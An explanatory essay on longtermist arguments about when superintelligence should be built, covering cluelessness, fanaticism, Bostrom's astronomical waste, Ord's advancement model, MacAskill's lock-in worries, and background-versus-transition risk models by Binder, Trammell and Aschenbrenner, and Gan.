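The Earth-bound result, which seems to defeat the argument, depends heavily on Tarsney's pessimistic estimate of how much money can reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that $1 million reduces the risk by 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times his estimate. With that figure, reducing risk is the better option even in the Earth-bound case, and even if the rate is as high as 0.6 per cent a year. So the dispute again depends on how much $1 million of AI safety work achieves.

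Tarsney responds by assigning probabilities to different scenarios instead of relying on single best guesses. He gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives the same chance to a rate of one event per million years or lower. Those assumptions alone make reducing existential risk at least 47 times as good as public health. Adding a 1 per cent chance of very fast settlement and a one-in-a-million chance that stars will power vast numbers of digital minds raises the figure to 160 billion. He concludes that longtermism survives if we are willing to maximise expected value, but that this result may depend on minuscule probabilities.

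His model covers attempts to put the world into a lasting state, such as survival. It leaves out attempts to make a good future arrive sooner, so it does not directly test the case for faster AI development. It suggests that changes to laws or institutions are worth less than preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo them. An AI treaty that lapsed after twenty years would have lasting value only if those twenty years changed how the transition to superintelligence turned out.

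### When nobody can tell whether an act helps

Even a rescue like the one Singer imagined can end in disaster. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, recounts a story about Johann Kühberger, who is said to have pulled the young Adolf Hitler out of the Danube. Almost any act might have consequences like this, because small changes to people's days affect who meets whom and which children they conceive.

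Accidents of that kind needn't stop anyone from acting. A rescuer has no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future peacemaker, so the possibilities balance in expectation. *The Cluelessness Objection*, published on a utilitarian website, makes a similar reply. It argues that if we have no idea what the remote consequences will be, they give us no reason for or against the act, so we can decide by its visible benefits.

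Greaves pointed out a harder case, which she calls complex cluelessness, where there are definite reasons to expect good long-run effects and definite reasons to expect bad ones, with no obvious way to weigh them. Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to publish a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably. Other developers could adopt it, so fewer of them would build systems that pursue their own goals. But a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product, so publication might attract investment, bring superintelligence closer and leave less time for the problems the method doesn't solve. It might also give a would-be dictator a more obedient tool.

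Suppose wider use of the method lowers the chance of catastrophe by between one and ten in a million, and the other effects raise it by between one and ten in a million. The net effect then ranges from nine in a million better to nine in a million worse. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that means between 900 million expected lives saved and 900 million lost, and the convenience to today's users is negligible by comparison.

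Mogensen thinks the obvious response, making a best guess and acting on it, understates how little we know, and that a single precise probability would be a pretence. He instead represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability assignments, all compatible with the evidence. Under the maximality rule, the person should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set. In the example, publishing has the higher expected value on some assignments and secrecy on others, so the rule permits either.

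Mogensen applies this to charity. Saving children from malaria may raise or lower the future population, and a larger population may make the long-run future better or worse. So an impartial donor may be free to support the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on each sick child's wish, instead of buying bed nets. He suspects the same is true of warning people about dangerous AI, since nobody has good evidence that such warnings reduce the risk. He is still inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are correct, but he can't find a theory that both supports them and adequately accounts for the uncertainty.

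The maximality rule has problems of its own. Imagine two bets on an event whose probability you can't pin down. One pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, but the rule lets you turn down each in succession. A stricter rule, judging every act by its worst expected value, avoids this but requires extreme pessimism. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that the unknown consequences probably don't cancel out and probably matter more than the ones we can assess. But he treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, which new evidence could easily change. On that approach, a person can still act on a best guess while putting a high value on finding out more.

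Working directly on known existential risks doesn't always avoid the problem, though many longtermists hope it does. Ord thinks research into deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea, because people would be more likely to use the technology to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. Thorstad adds that if estimates of existential risk work left out three important factors, they have probably left out others.

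Cluelessness about the far future undermines confident advice either to slow AI development or to speed it up. Somebody who opposes a pause because its long-run effects are unknowable can't also claim to know that faster development would make the future safer. Carrying on as before isn't a safe default either, because its long-run effects are just as hard to foresee.

### Tiny probabilities, enormous prizes

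Longtermists have answered several of these objections by arguing that even a small chance of a vast future keeps the expected value high. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, cites an estimate of 10⁵² future lives. If that estimate has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, it contributes 10⁴³ expected lives, far more than any plausible estimate for bed nets. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that a large enough prize makes a gamble better than any certain benefit, however small the chance of winning. By the same reasoning, you should give your wallet to someone who promises you 10⁵² happy lives in return, even though that person is almost certainly lying.

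Fanaticism is hard to reject without accepting something else that seems wrong. A 99 per cent chance of saving a billion people seems better than saving a million for certain. Multiplying the prize by a thousand and reducing its probability by 1 per cent again also looks like an improvement. After 4,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10¹⁷. Beckstead and Thomas use reasoning of this kind to show that one has to accept the final gamble, refuse one of the steps, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

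Each way of refusing has a price:

- **Ignore probabilities below some threshold.** Any threshold is arbitrary, and people can slip under it together. If a million donors each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, each may ignore the effect of their own gift, although their combined effect is one in a thousand.
- **Put a ceiling on how much value can count.** Near the ceiling, saving billions more people would be worth almost nothing, and one would pass up a huge gain to avoid a tiny extra risk of losing what one has.
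- **Deny that a series of improvements adds up.** One could then prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and have no best option among the three.

On Tarsney's more permissive view, people may ignore small probabilities in some cases, depending on how uncertain they are about everything else of value in the world. He thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough that they must still prioritize existential risk when it has the higher expected value, but he calls the case borderline.

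How much the worry about fanaticism matters for AI depends on who is choosing. In Tarsney's comparison, the advantage of reducing existential risk might rest on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though more favourable assumptions raise it to around 10⁻⁸. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a donor who gives $1,000 to AI safety has a one-in-100-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. A government that could cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent by changing the date of superintelligence would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing one. People buy insurance against less likely events, and the worry about fanaticism gives the government no reason to ignore the difference, whichever date is safer.

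## If the future could be so large, why not reach it sooner?

Delaying superintelligence to make it safer also delays the good future that could follow. If that future could hold as many lives as longtermists think, even a short delay seems an enormous loss. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the loss and argued that a utilitarian should usually accept it for the sake of safety.

### Lives lost per second

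Stars are giving off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, so Bostrom counts every year before it spreads through space as a loss of the lives it could have supported. His estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. A larger region would give a larger estimate, but aliens would be more likely to have settled parts of it first.

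He puts the number of stars in the supercluster at about 10¹³. Each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ digital minds at a time. Across the supercluster, that makes:

10¹³ stars × 10²⁵ minds = 10³⁸ minds

If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay. Even if minds can't run on computers, Bostrom calculates a loss of over 10¹³ lives per second, assuming ten billion biological humans could live around an average star.

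These numbers seem to make faster settlement the best cause in the world. Someone who brought settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, and Bostrom remarks that few other causes could match that. He points out that non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty should also regret the waste, as long as they think that more of these things is better and that it doesn't matter when they occur.

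### Why safety outweighs speed

Delay loses only the time spent waiting, not the whole future that an existential catastrophe would destroy. Bostrom states this trade-off without algebra, but deriving it takes only a few lines.

Suppose a good future could run from now until a fixed date T years away, producing the same value every year. Humanity reaches it with probability p, so its expected value is pT. Waiting D years shortens the good future to T − D years but raises the probability of reaching it to p + d. Waiting is better when:

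(p + d)(T − D) > pT

Multiplying out and cancelling pT leaves dT > (p + d)D. The delay is therefore worth it when:

D < Td ÷ (p + d)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If a successful future would last a billion years and waiting raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, any delay shorter than 10 million years is worth it. People can realistically delay technology only by years or decades, so Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

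The 10²⁹ lives per second have no effect on this result. A richer universe makes delay cost more lives, but it makes extinction cost more in exactly the same proportion, so the number cancels out. The length of the future doesn't cancel. Starting from a 90 per cent chance of success, the formula gives these trade-offs:

| Length of the good future | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point of safety | Extra safety needed to justify a ten-year delay |
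|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 11 million years | 0.0000009 percentage points |
| 1 million years | 11,000 years | 0.0009 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 110 years | 0.09 percentage points |
| 500 years | 5.5 years | 1.8 percentage points |

In Thorstad's model, survival is worth roughly 500 years if every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. A ten-year pause would then have to raise humanity's chance of survival by nearly two percentage points to justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent might well think a good pause could do that, but they would need an argument for it. If survival were worth a billion years, almost any improvement in safety would be enough, even one too small to detect.

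The derivation also assumes that a good year is worth the same whenever it comes. Bostrom says the waste would remain enormous even with some discounting of the future. That seems right, but the comparison between speed and safety is much more sensitive to discounting. If well-being loses 1 per cent of its value for every year it lies in the future, gaining a percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. Timing also matters on a person-affecting view, because people alive today may die waiting. Bostrom raised this problem in 2003 and returned to it in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

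Most importantly, the case for waiting depends on it making humanity safer, and d could be negative if other dangers build up in the meantime. With a billion-year future, a ten-year delay that lowered the chance of survival by one in a million would lose the equivalent of 1,000 good years, on top of the ten spent waiting.

### How fast is the universe slipping away?

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives another way to measure what we lose by delaying. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything we could send. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach at the speed of light, and Ord calculates that we lose about three a year.

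In relative terms, that is about one part in 5 billion. We would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies by delaying a million years, and 1 per cent by delaying 50 million. The losses become serious only after much longer delays, reaching about 20 per cent after a billion years. In 150 billion years, we could no longer reach any galaxy outside our own group of 55.

Ord asks whether this is a reason to rush and answers "Not really." Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but he thinks the proportion lost usually matters more. By that measure, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of setting out by one part in 5 billion. An equally small improvement in the speed of the spacecraft, or in what the civilisation does when it arrives, would also justify the delay.

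Ord's 50 million years is longer than Bostrom's 10 million because Ord counts galaxies that we can no longer reach, whereas Bostrom counts starlight that goes to waste while we wait. Ord's figures also depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and he notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. But the model would have to be very wrong before a decade mattered much. If a ten-year pause in AI postponed the first departures by ten years, we would lose about one in 500 million of the galaxies we could otherwise reach.

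### Does it help to bring everything forward?

Bostrom grants that, safety aside, reaching a good future sooner has some value. Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that even this value depends on how humanity comes to an end.

He draws that story as a curve whose height at any moment is the value humanity is producing per year. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. An "advancement" shifts the rest of the curve earlier, as if science, wealth, institutions and morals had all suddenly jumped ahead by a year.

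Suppose humanity now produces one unit of value a year and will produce ten in its final year. What a one-year advancement achieves depends on whether the end date moves:

- If the end date stays fixed, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains an extra year at the final level. The future improves by 10 − 1 = 9 units.
- If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets nothing in exchange. The future gets worse by 1 unit.

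In general, if the end date is fixed, advancing progress gains (final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced. If the end comes earlier by the same number of years, it loses present value per year × years advanced. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, because you get to the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

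The death of the Sun or an asteroid strike would come on the same date however quickly we progressed. War fought with new weapons, or the exhaustion of some vital resource, would probably come sooner if progress were faster. Superintelligence could be a risk of this second kind. If it is going to kill everyone soon after somebody builds it, building it a year earlier would end humanity a year earlier. Bostrom assumes the more favourable case in his estimate of astronomical waste, in which civilisation reaches its peak earlier and the stars still burn out at the same time.

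This is a problem for people who want faster progress in general. Historians can show that progress has made lives longer, freer and richer, but they can't tell from this whether it will also make humanity end sooner. Many economic models leave the problem out because they assume that progress continues for ever, so there is always a later, better year to borrow from. Ord likens this to a Ponzi scheme. He says he isn't arguing that progress is bad, only that the usual case for advancing it is incomplete.

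The gap may be narrower than it appears. In the example, the expected gain from a one-year advancement is ten units times the probability that the end date is fixed, minus the one unit skipped. This is positive if the probability is above 10 per cent. If the final years would be a thousand times better than today, a probability above 0.1 per cent is enough. Someone optimistic about the distant future can therefore think that humanity will probably destroy itself and still expect uniform progress to do some good.

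Reaching a large future sooner would probably do much less good than making humanity safer. Speeding up progress adds the same amount of value however long the future lasts, whereas preventing extinction saves the whole future. If humanity will spend most of a million years at a high, stable level of value, getting there a year earlier is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

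Ord allows one exception. If value grew exponentially until the end, being a year ahead would make every later year better by the same percentage, so the benefit would be proportional to the value of the whole future. He doubts that value can grow that way for long. A civilisation spreading through space fills a sphere, so its resources grow only with the cube of time.

Making progress permanently faster, say by 1 per cent, could also be worth far more than a single jump ahead. But somebody else would usually have made the same breakthrough a little later. Farming, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, so the one that succeeds will probably only have brought it forward by a few months or years.

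Ord thinks that efforts to advance progress can rival work on existential risk only if they also change the direction of progress, for example by bringing forward defensive technologies or moral progress. This extends the idea of differential technological development to morals and institutions. He accepts the uncomfortable implication that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts must be even worse. Those parts might include much of science, technology and economic growth.

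### How good would the surviving future be?

The discussion so far has treated the future as either going well or being lost. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the differences between futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as survival itself.

The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, multiplies the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe by the quality of the future that follows. If the chance is 80 per cent and the future would be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one, the expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the risk.

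These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views. His estimate of quality is low because he thinks a near-best future requires getting several things right at once, such as the treatment of digital minds, the sharing of resources in space and the distribution of power. If the value of the future is the product of how well we do on each, scoring 60 per cent on five independent problems gives only 8 per cent overall. A world without poverty or war could therefore fall far short of the best possible future, even though it would be wonderful by present standards.

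Many people would reject that multiplication. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people with hardly any suffering. MacAskill and Assadi concede that, intuitively, nobody should give this up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. If such a future is already 80 per cent as good as the best, and the chance of survival is also 80 per cent, perfecting the future and removing the risk are equally valuable. The factor of 36 therefore depends on a contestable judgement about what is good. MacAskill also admits that improving the future may be harder than protecting it, so he claims only that the two are roughly comparable.

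Even so, his argument is a problem for Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an OK outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a world government that would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction from engineered plagues, but would make all of future civilisation 5 per cent worse by entrenching authoritarian control. The expected value of the future is 99 per cent of its maximum without the government and 95 per cent with it. Under Bostrom's rule, the government would still be the better choice.

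Bostrom defends the rule by arguing that most futures will turn out either very good or very bad. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* adds that most ways of permanently locking in the wrong values might leave us with less than a tenth of what was possible, which would make them existential catastrophes too. That would save the rule, but only by broadening existential risk to include, for example, a badly written constitution. People who follow the rule would then have to worry about much the same things as MacAskill.

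Quality changes the sum for delay as well. If waiting leaves the chance of survival alone but raises the quality of the future from q to q + e, the same algebra gives:

D < Te ÷ (q + e)

If the future lasts a billion years and its starting quality is 10 per cent, improving that quality by a tenth of a percentage point justifies a delay of almost 10 million years. So even someone certain that AI won't kill anyone could have a strong reason to slow it down, provided the extra time would make the future better.

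### Whose values would last?

In the past, bad regimes have ended because rulers died, rivals invaded or the next generation wanted something else. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of MacAskill's essays, explains how AGI could remove all three causes. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce its constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. If the AGI's successors seemed to be drifting, the government could reload the original to check them. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling every post in the Politburo with digital copies of himself. Rulers might not need to suppress dissent if they could design most new minds to agree with them.

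A government could gain permanent control in stages, without having to plan for it at the start. It might secure itself for ten years, use those years to make itself safe for another twenty, and use those for another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

Rushing to AGI therefore risks permanently entrenching the values of whoever holds power when it arrives. It also leaves less time to discuss questions that hardly anyone has considered, such as which rights digital minds should have. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless renewed. The countries that founded the satellite network Intelsat similarly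 started with interim agreements, which helped persuade governments other than the United States to join.

Slowing down could also make the future worse. One way to slow down is to give a single country or project such a large lead that it has time to stop and think. But that concentrates power, which is one of MacAskill's greatest fears. He would prefer the leader to be a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a country in which several companies share the technology. Even a delay that doesn't change the balance of power might not improve the future, because the people in charge in 2045 may be no wiser than those in charge in 2035.

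MacAskill would also postpone settling space, because the first groups to claim other star systems might be able to hold them indefinitely. That delay, at least, would sacrifice little. Ord estimates that if humanity spent a century debating who should own the galaxies, it would lose about 300 of the 20 billion now within reach.

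## When would building AI sooner lower the total risk of catastrophe?

Delaying AI for a century to debate who should own the galaxies does little harm only if humanity survives that century. Engineered plagues or a nuclear war could end civilisation in the meantime, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent both. So even people who care only about safety and expect AI to be dangerous can have a reason to want it sooner.

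Their argument depends on the difference between background risk and transition risk. Background risk is danger that builds up every year while the world stays in its present state, so a longer wait means more of it. Transition risk is the one-off danger of passing through a change such as the arrival of superintelligence. Humanity faces it whenever the change comes, but good preparation can make it smaller. (Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the terms "state risk" and "step risk".)

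In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it, the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, but not indefinitely.

### How long is it worth waiting?

In 2021 Binder published a minimal model of this choice. It needs only the background risk per year, b, and the chance p(T) that a superintelligence launched after T years wipes out humanity. A successful launch ends the background risk for good. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore:

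e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T))

The exponential is the chance of surviving the wait, and 1 − p(T) is the chance of surviving the launch. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer but adds a year of background risk. It pays to wait as long as:

yearly fall in p > b × (1 − p)

The loss on the right is slightly less than b because some worlds lost to a background catastrophe would have been lost at the launch anyway.

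Suppose p starts at 10 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its current level each year, which is half a percentage point in the first year. If b is 0.1 per cent, that year costs only 0.09 points, so waiting is better. It stays better for about 33 years, until p is down to 2 per cent, and the chance of survival rises from 90 to about 95 per cent. If b is 1 per cent, the first year of waiting costs 0.9 points and gains 0.5, so it is best to launch at once. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates:

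| Years of waiting | Survival if b is 0.1% a year | Survival if b is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 93% | 85% |
| 33 | 95% | 71% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |

Even with the lower background risk, waiting a century leaves humanity no better off than launching at once, although the launch itself would by then be almost perfectly safe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns advocates of a pause about waiting too long. He thinks very high standards for ending a pause, such as a formal proof of safety, could keep it going after it has stopped being worthwhile.

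Carlsmith still expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by several years. He puts background risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent a century, so waiting has to lower the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points a year to be worthwhile. He thinks this is "quite easy to achieve" for years, though perhaps not for decades. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a similar background risk, about 7 per cent over a century from everything except AI. In the example above, launching immediately is best only if the background risk b exceeds 0.56 per cent a year, which is a 43 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's or Ord's figure therefore needs a reason other than background risk to build AI sooner.

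Slow progress on safety could make it better to launch AI sooner. If b is 0.1 per cent and safety work removes less than 0.9 per cent of the AI risk each year, it is again best to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. Very fast progress also shortens the wait. If the AI risk fell by two-thirds every year, the best wait would be just over four years, since there would soon be little risk left to remove. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a model that counts only people alive today.

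The answer also depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears destruction in a war may face a background risk of 1 per cent a year, even if humanity's is 0.1 per cent. In the example, that government would launch as soon as p fell below 17 per cent, whereas humanity would do best to wait until p fell to 2 per cent.

### Would faster growth make the world safer?

Binder's model takes the background risk as given. Growth economists try to explain it. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft that he revised in 2020, assumes that consumption makes the world more dangerous and that safety goods, such as better locks on nuclear weapons, make it less so:

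yearly risk = constant × consumption^ε ÷ safety goods^β

If ε is larger than β, doubling both consumption and safety makes the world more dangerous. Growth can still reduce the danger, because richer people choose to spend a larger share of their income on safety. A second car improves someone's life less than the first, but staying alive is worth more to them as their life gets better. They would make this choice even if they cared little about the distant future. Risk may therefore rise with growth at first and later fall, in an upside-down U that economists call a Kuznets curve. But if ε is much larger than β and research yields less and less, no amount of safety spending can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

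According to a forum *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that the worst risks probably come from new technology rather than consumption. A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, makes the yearly risk depend directly on the level of technology. In their model, people can reduce the risk by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible.

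Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose one stretch of development carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe a year and takes 50 years at the present pace, for a total risk of about 10 per cent. At twice the pace, it takes 25 years and the total is about 5 per cent. The dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but so do the means of controlling them. With faster growth, people also become rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner.

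Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year and faces a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1 per cent today. The risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is roughly 65 per cent. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If this meant launching superintelligence before it was ready, about 1.1 percentage points of extra transition risk would cancel the benefit.

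### What would reverse the result?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, long-run survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people grow richer. The parameter γ measures how quickly it falls. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of an extra pound. When γ is 1.5, as in the paper's illustration, doubling consumption cuts that value by almost two-thirds. If γ is above 1, giving up 1% of their income matters less to people as they grow richer, so they keep spending more on safety. If γ is 1 or lower, the risk never falls fast enough and catastrophe is certain eventually. If γ is below 1, faster growth can even make the catastrophe happen sooner.

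The benefit of speed is also less certain when the danger comes from developing new technologies, not from living with them. If doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, because humanity faces twice the risk for half the time. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles. That could happen with AI if companies in a hurry ran dangerous experiments more often and took less care over each one.

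Good policy can help, especially when one safety measure covers many projects. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens costs the same whether it protects people from one risky experiment or ten, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Testing AI models seems more like providing protective equipment, since each new model needs its own tests.

Policy also has to keep up with technology. In one example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safeguards improve on a fixed timetable however fast technology advances, so speeding up technology reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. Their more optimistic results assume that governments respond well to the risks, which is a strong assumption for AI. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, even if they are rich. *The Economics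 of p(doom)* (2025) adds that people might recognise the danger too late, after AI systems' values have become fixed. Greater wealth would do little to solve that problem either.

In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, takes their work to mean that pausing technology "merely increases exposure time". That goes too far because, according to a passage 2PM itself quotes, faster growth raises transition risk if the risk grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. A positive risk-minimising growth rate also doesn't show that AI is now developing too slowly. In the main models, all technologies speed up together, whereas a pause in frontier AI could let work on vaccines and clean energy continue.

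### The danger of getting stuck

MacAskill makes a related argument about technological stagnation in *What We Owe the Future*. According to *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical review on Crooked Timber, he expects progress to slow because new ideas become harder to find and because people have fewer children as countries grow richer. Eventually, there would be fewer researchers working on harder problems. Humanity might then spend centuries able to engineer plagues but not to defend against them. AI could help by making up for the shortage of researchers.

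At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five thousand. Going back to safer technology would help only temporarily. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the standoffs that followed again.

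Most longtermists would consider stagnation a disaster even if it were perfectly safe. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that it would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose nearly all of its potential.

These are good reasons not to ban advanced AI for ever, but they hardly count against a ten-year pause. A background risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 1 per cent over ten years, and the world would not run out of researchers in that time. MacAskill himself wants to slow the intelligence explosion, which is consistent with fearing permanent stagnation.

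A pause could still have unwelcome side effects. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. People still wanted more electricity, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more coal, which the movement's members hadn't campaigned for. Governments considering an AI pause would likewise need to ask what companies and rival states would do instead.

### Does time make AI safer?

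In Binder's model the risk from AI falls as the years pass, but time alone doesn't make AI safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two countries racing to build AGI, assumes that safety improves with research time, with diminishing returns. It also treats the time spent on safety research as equal to the time until AGI is deployed. In a real delay, companies could spend the time selling their existing models, or safety researchers might need stronger models before they could learn much more.

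In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates these possibilities with a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

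Half of the danger comes from running existing models and half from advancing to stronger ones. Slowing down without learning more about safety therefore increases the total risk, because the company makes the same advances but runs dangerous models for longer. A pause helps only through the safety research the company does during it. The company learns roughly twice as fast as usual if it moves its research computing to safety, but half as fast if it gives all its computing to customers.

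Gan then asks when a 12-month pause devoted to safety should begin:

| Safety research on the strongest models | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
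| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for stronger models makes a noticeable difference only if both they make research more productive and much of the early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, pausing at month 0 is only about three percentage points worse. None of these cases describes a world in which safety research makes no progress until stronger models exist. In that world, pausing at the start would only add risk, so it would be better to build the stronger models first.

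The large benefits in the table also depend on an assumption about how fast researchers learn. Gan sets the rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. At that rate, one month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, more than a year removes in the illustration of Binder's model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But Gan points out that nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk such research removes.

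Gan considers a regulator who wants to limit the monthly risk to about 5 per cent and delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can do both, and the regulator would have to accept a higher risk or a longer delay.

### What if AI makes other dangers worse first?

AI may increase background risk long before it can reduce it. Carlsmith thinks that the risk of a biological catastrophe could rise as AI helps more people design pathogens, and that defences may not improve fast enough to compensate. This is a reason to pause before AI can help people design pathogens.

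If the pause comes too late for that, the same danger becomes a reason to keep the pause short. Suppose AI has already raised the background risk from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, while superintelligence still carries a 10 per cent risk that falls by a twentieth each year. In Binder's model, the best wait then drops from 33 years to about two.

That calculation assumes that superintelligence would remove all of the background risk. Carlsmith doubts it would do so quickly, and expects that the years after a safe launch might still be dangerous. Only the risk that a launch would remove counts against waiting. If superintelligence removed half of the 0.5 per cent background risk, the best wait would be about 15 years.

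People could also reduce background risk during the pause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential technological development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Researchers might use AI systems well short of superintelligence to detect new pathogens and develop vaccines faster. If this brought background risk back to 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait would again be about 33 years.

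## What follows if only people alive today count?

An estimate of background risk such as 0.1 per cent a year covers only catastrophes that would end humanity or ruin its prospects, so it leaves out ordinary deaths. On a person-affecting view, those deaths matter a great deal, because nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might be the quickest way to improve it.

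In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when superintelligence should arrive if only people alive today count. In most of his models, they should accept a considerable risk and wait a few years at most. He had argued in "Astronomical Waste" that safety is worth almost any realistic delay, and his conclusion differs mainly because he now leaves out future generations. He had planned to cover them too, but left that to future work, which he warns "might never get done". He also states that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

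### How much risk would be worth taking?

The first model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

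(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold is high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33 per cent. Both thresholds rise if life is better after the launch. If each year then were worth two of today's, the threshold would be 98.6 per cent with 1,400 years and 67 per cent with 60.

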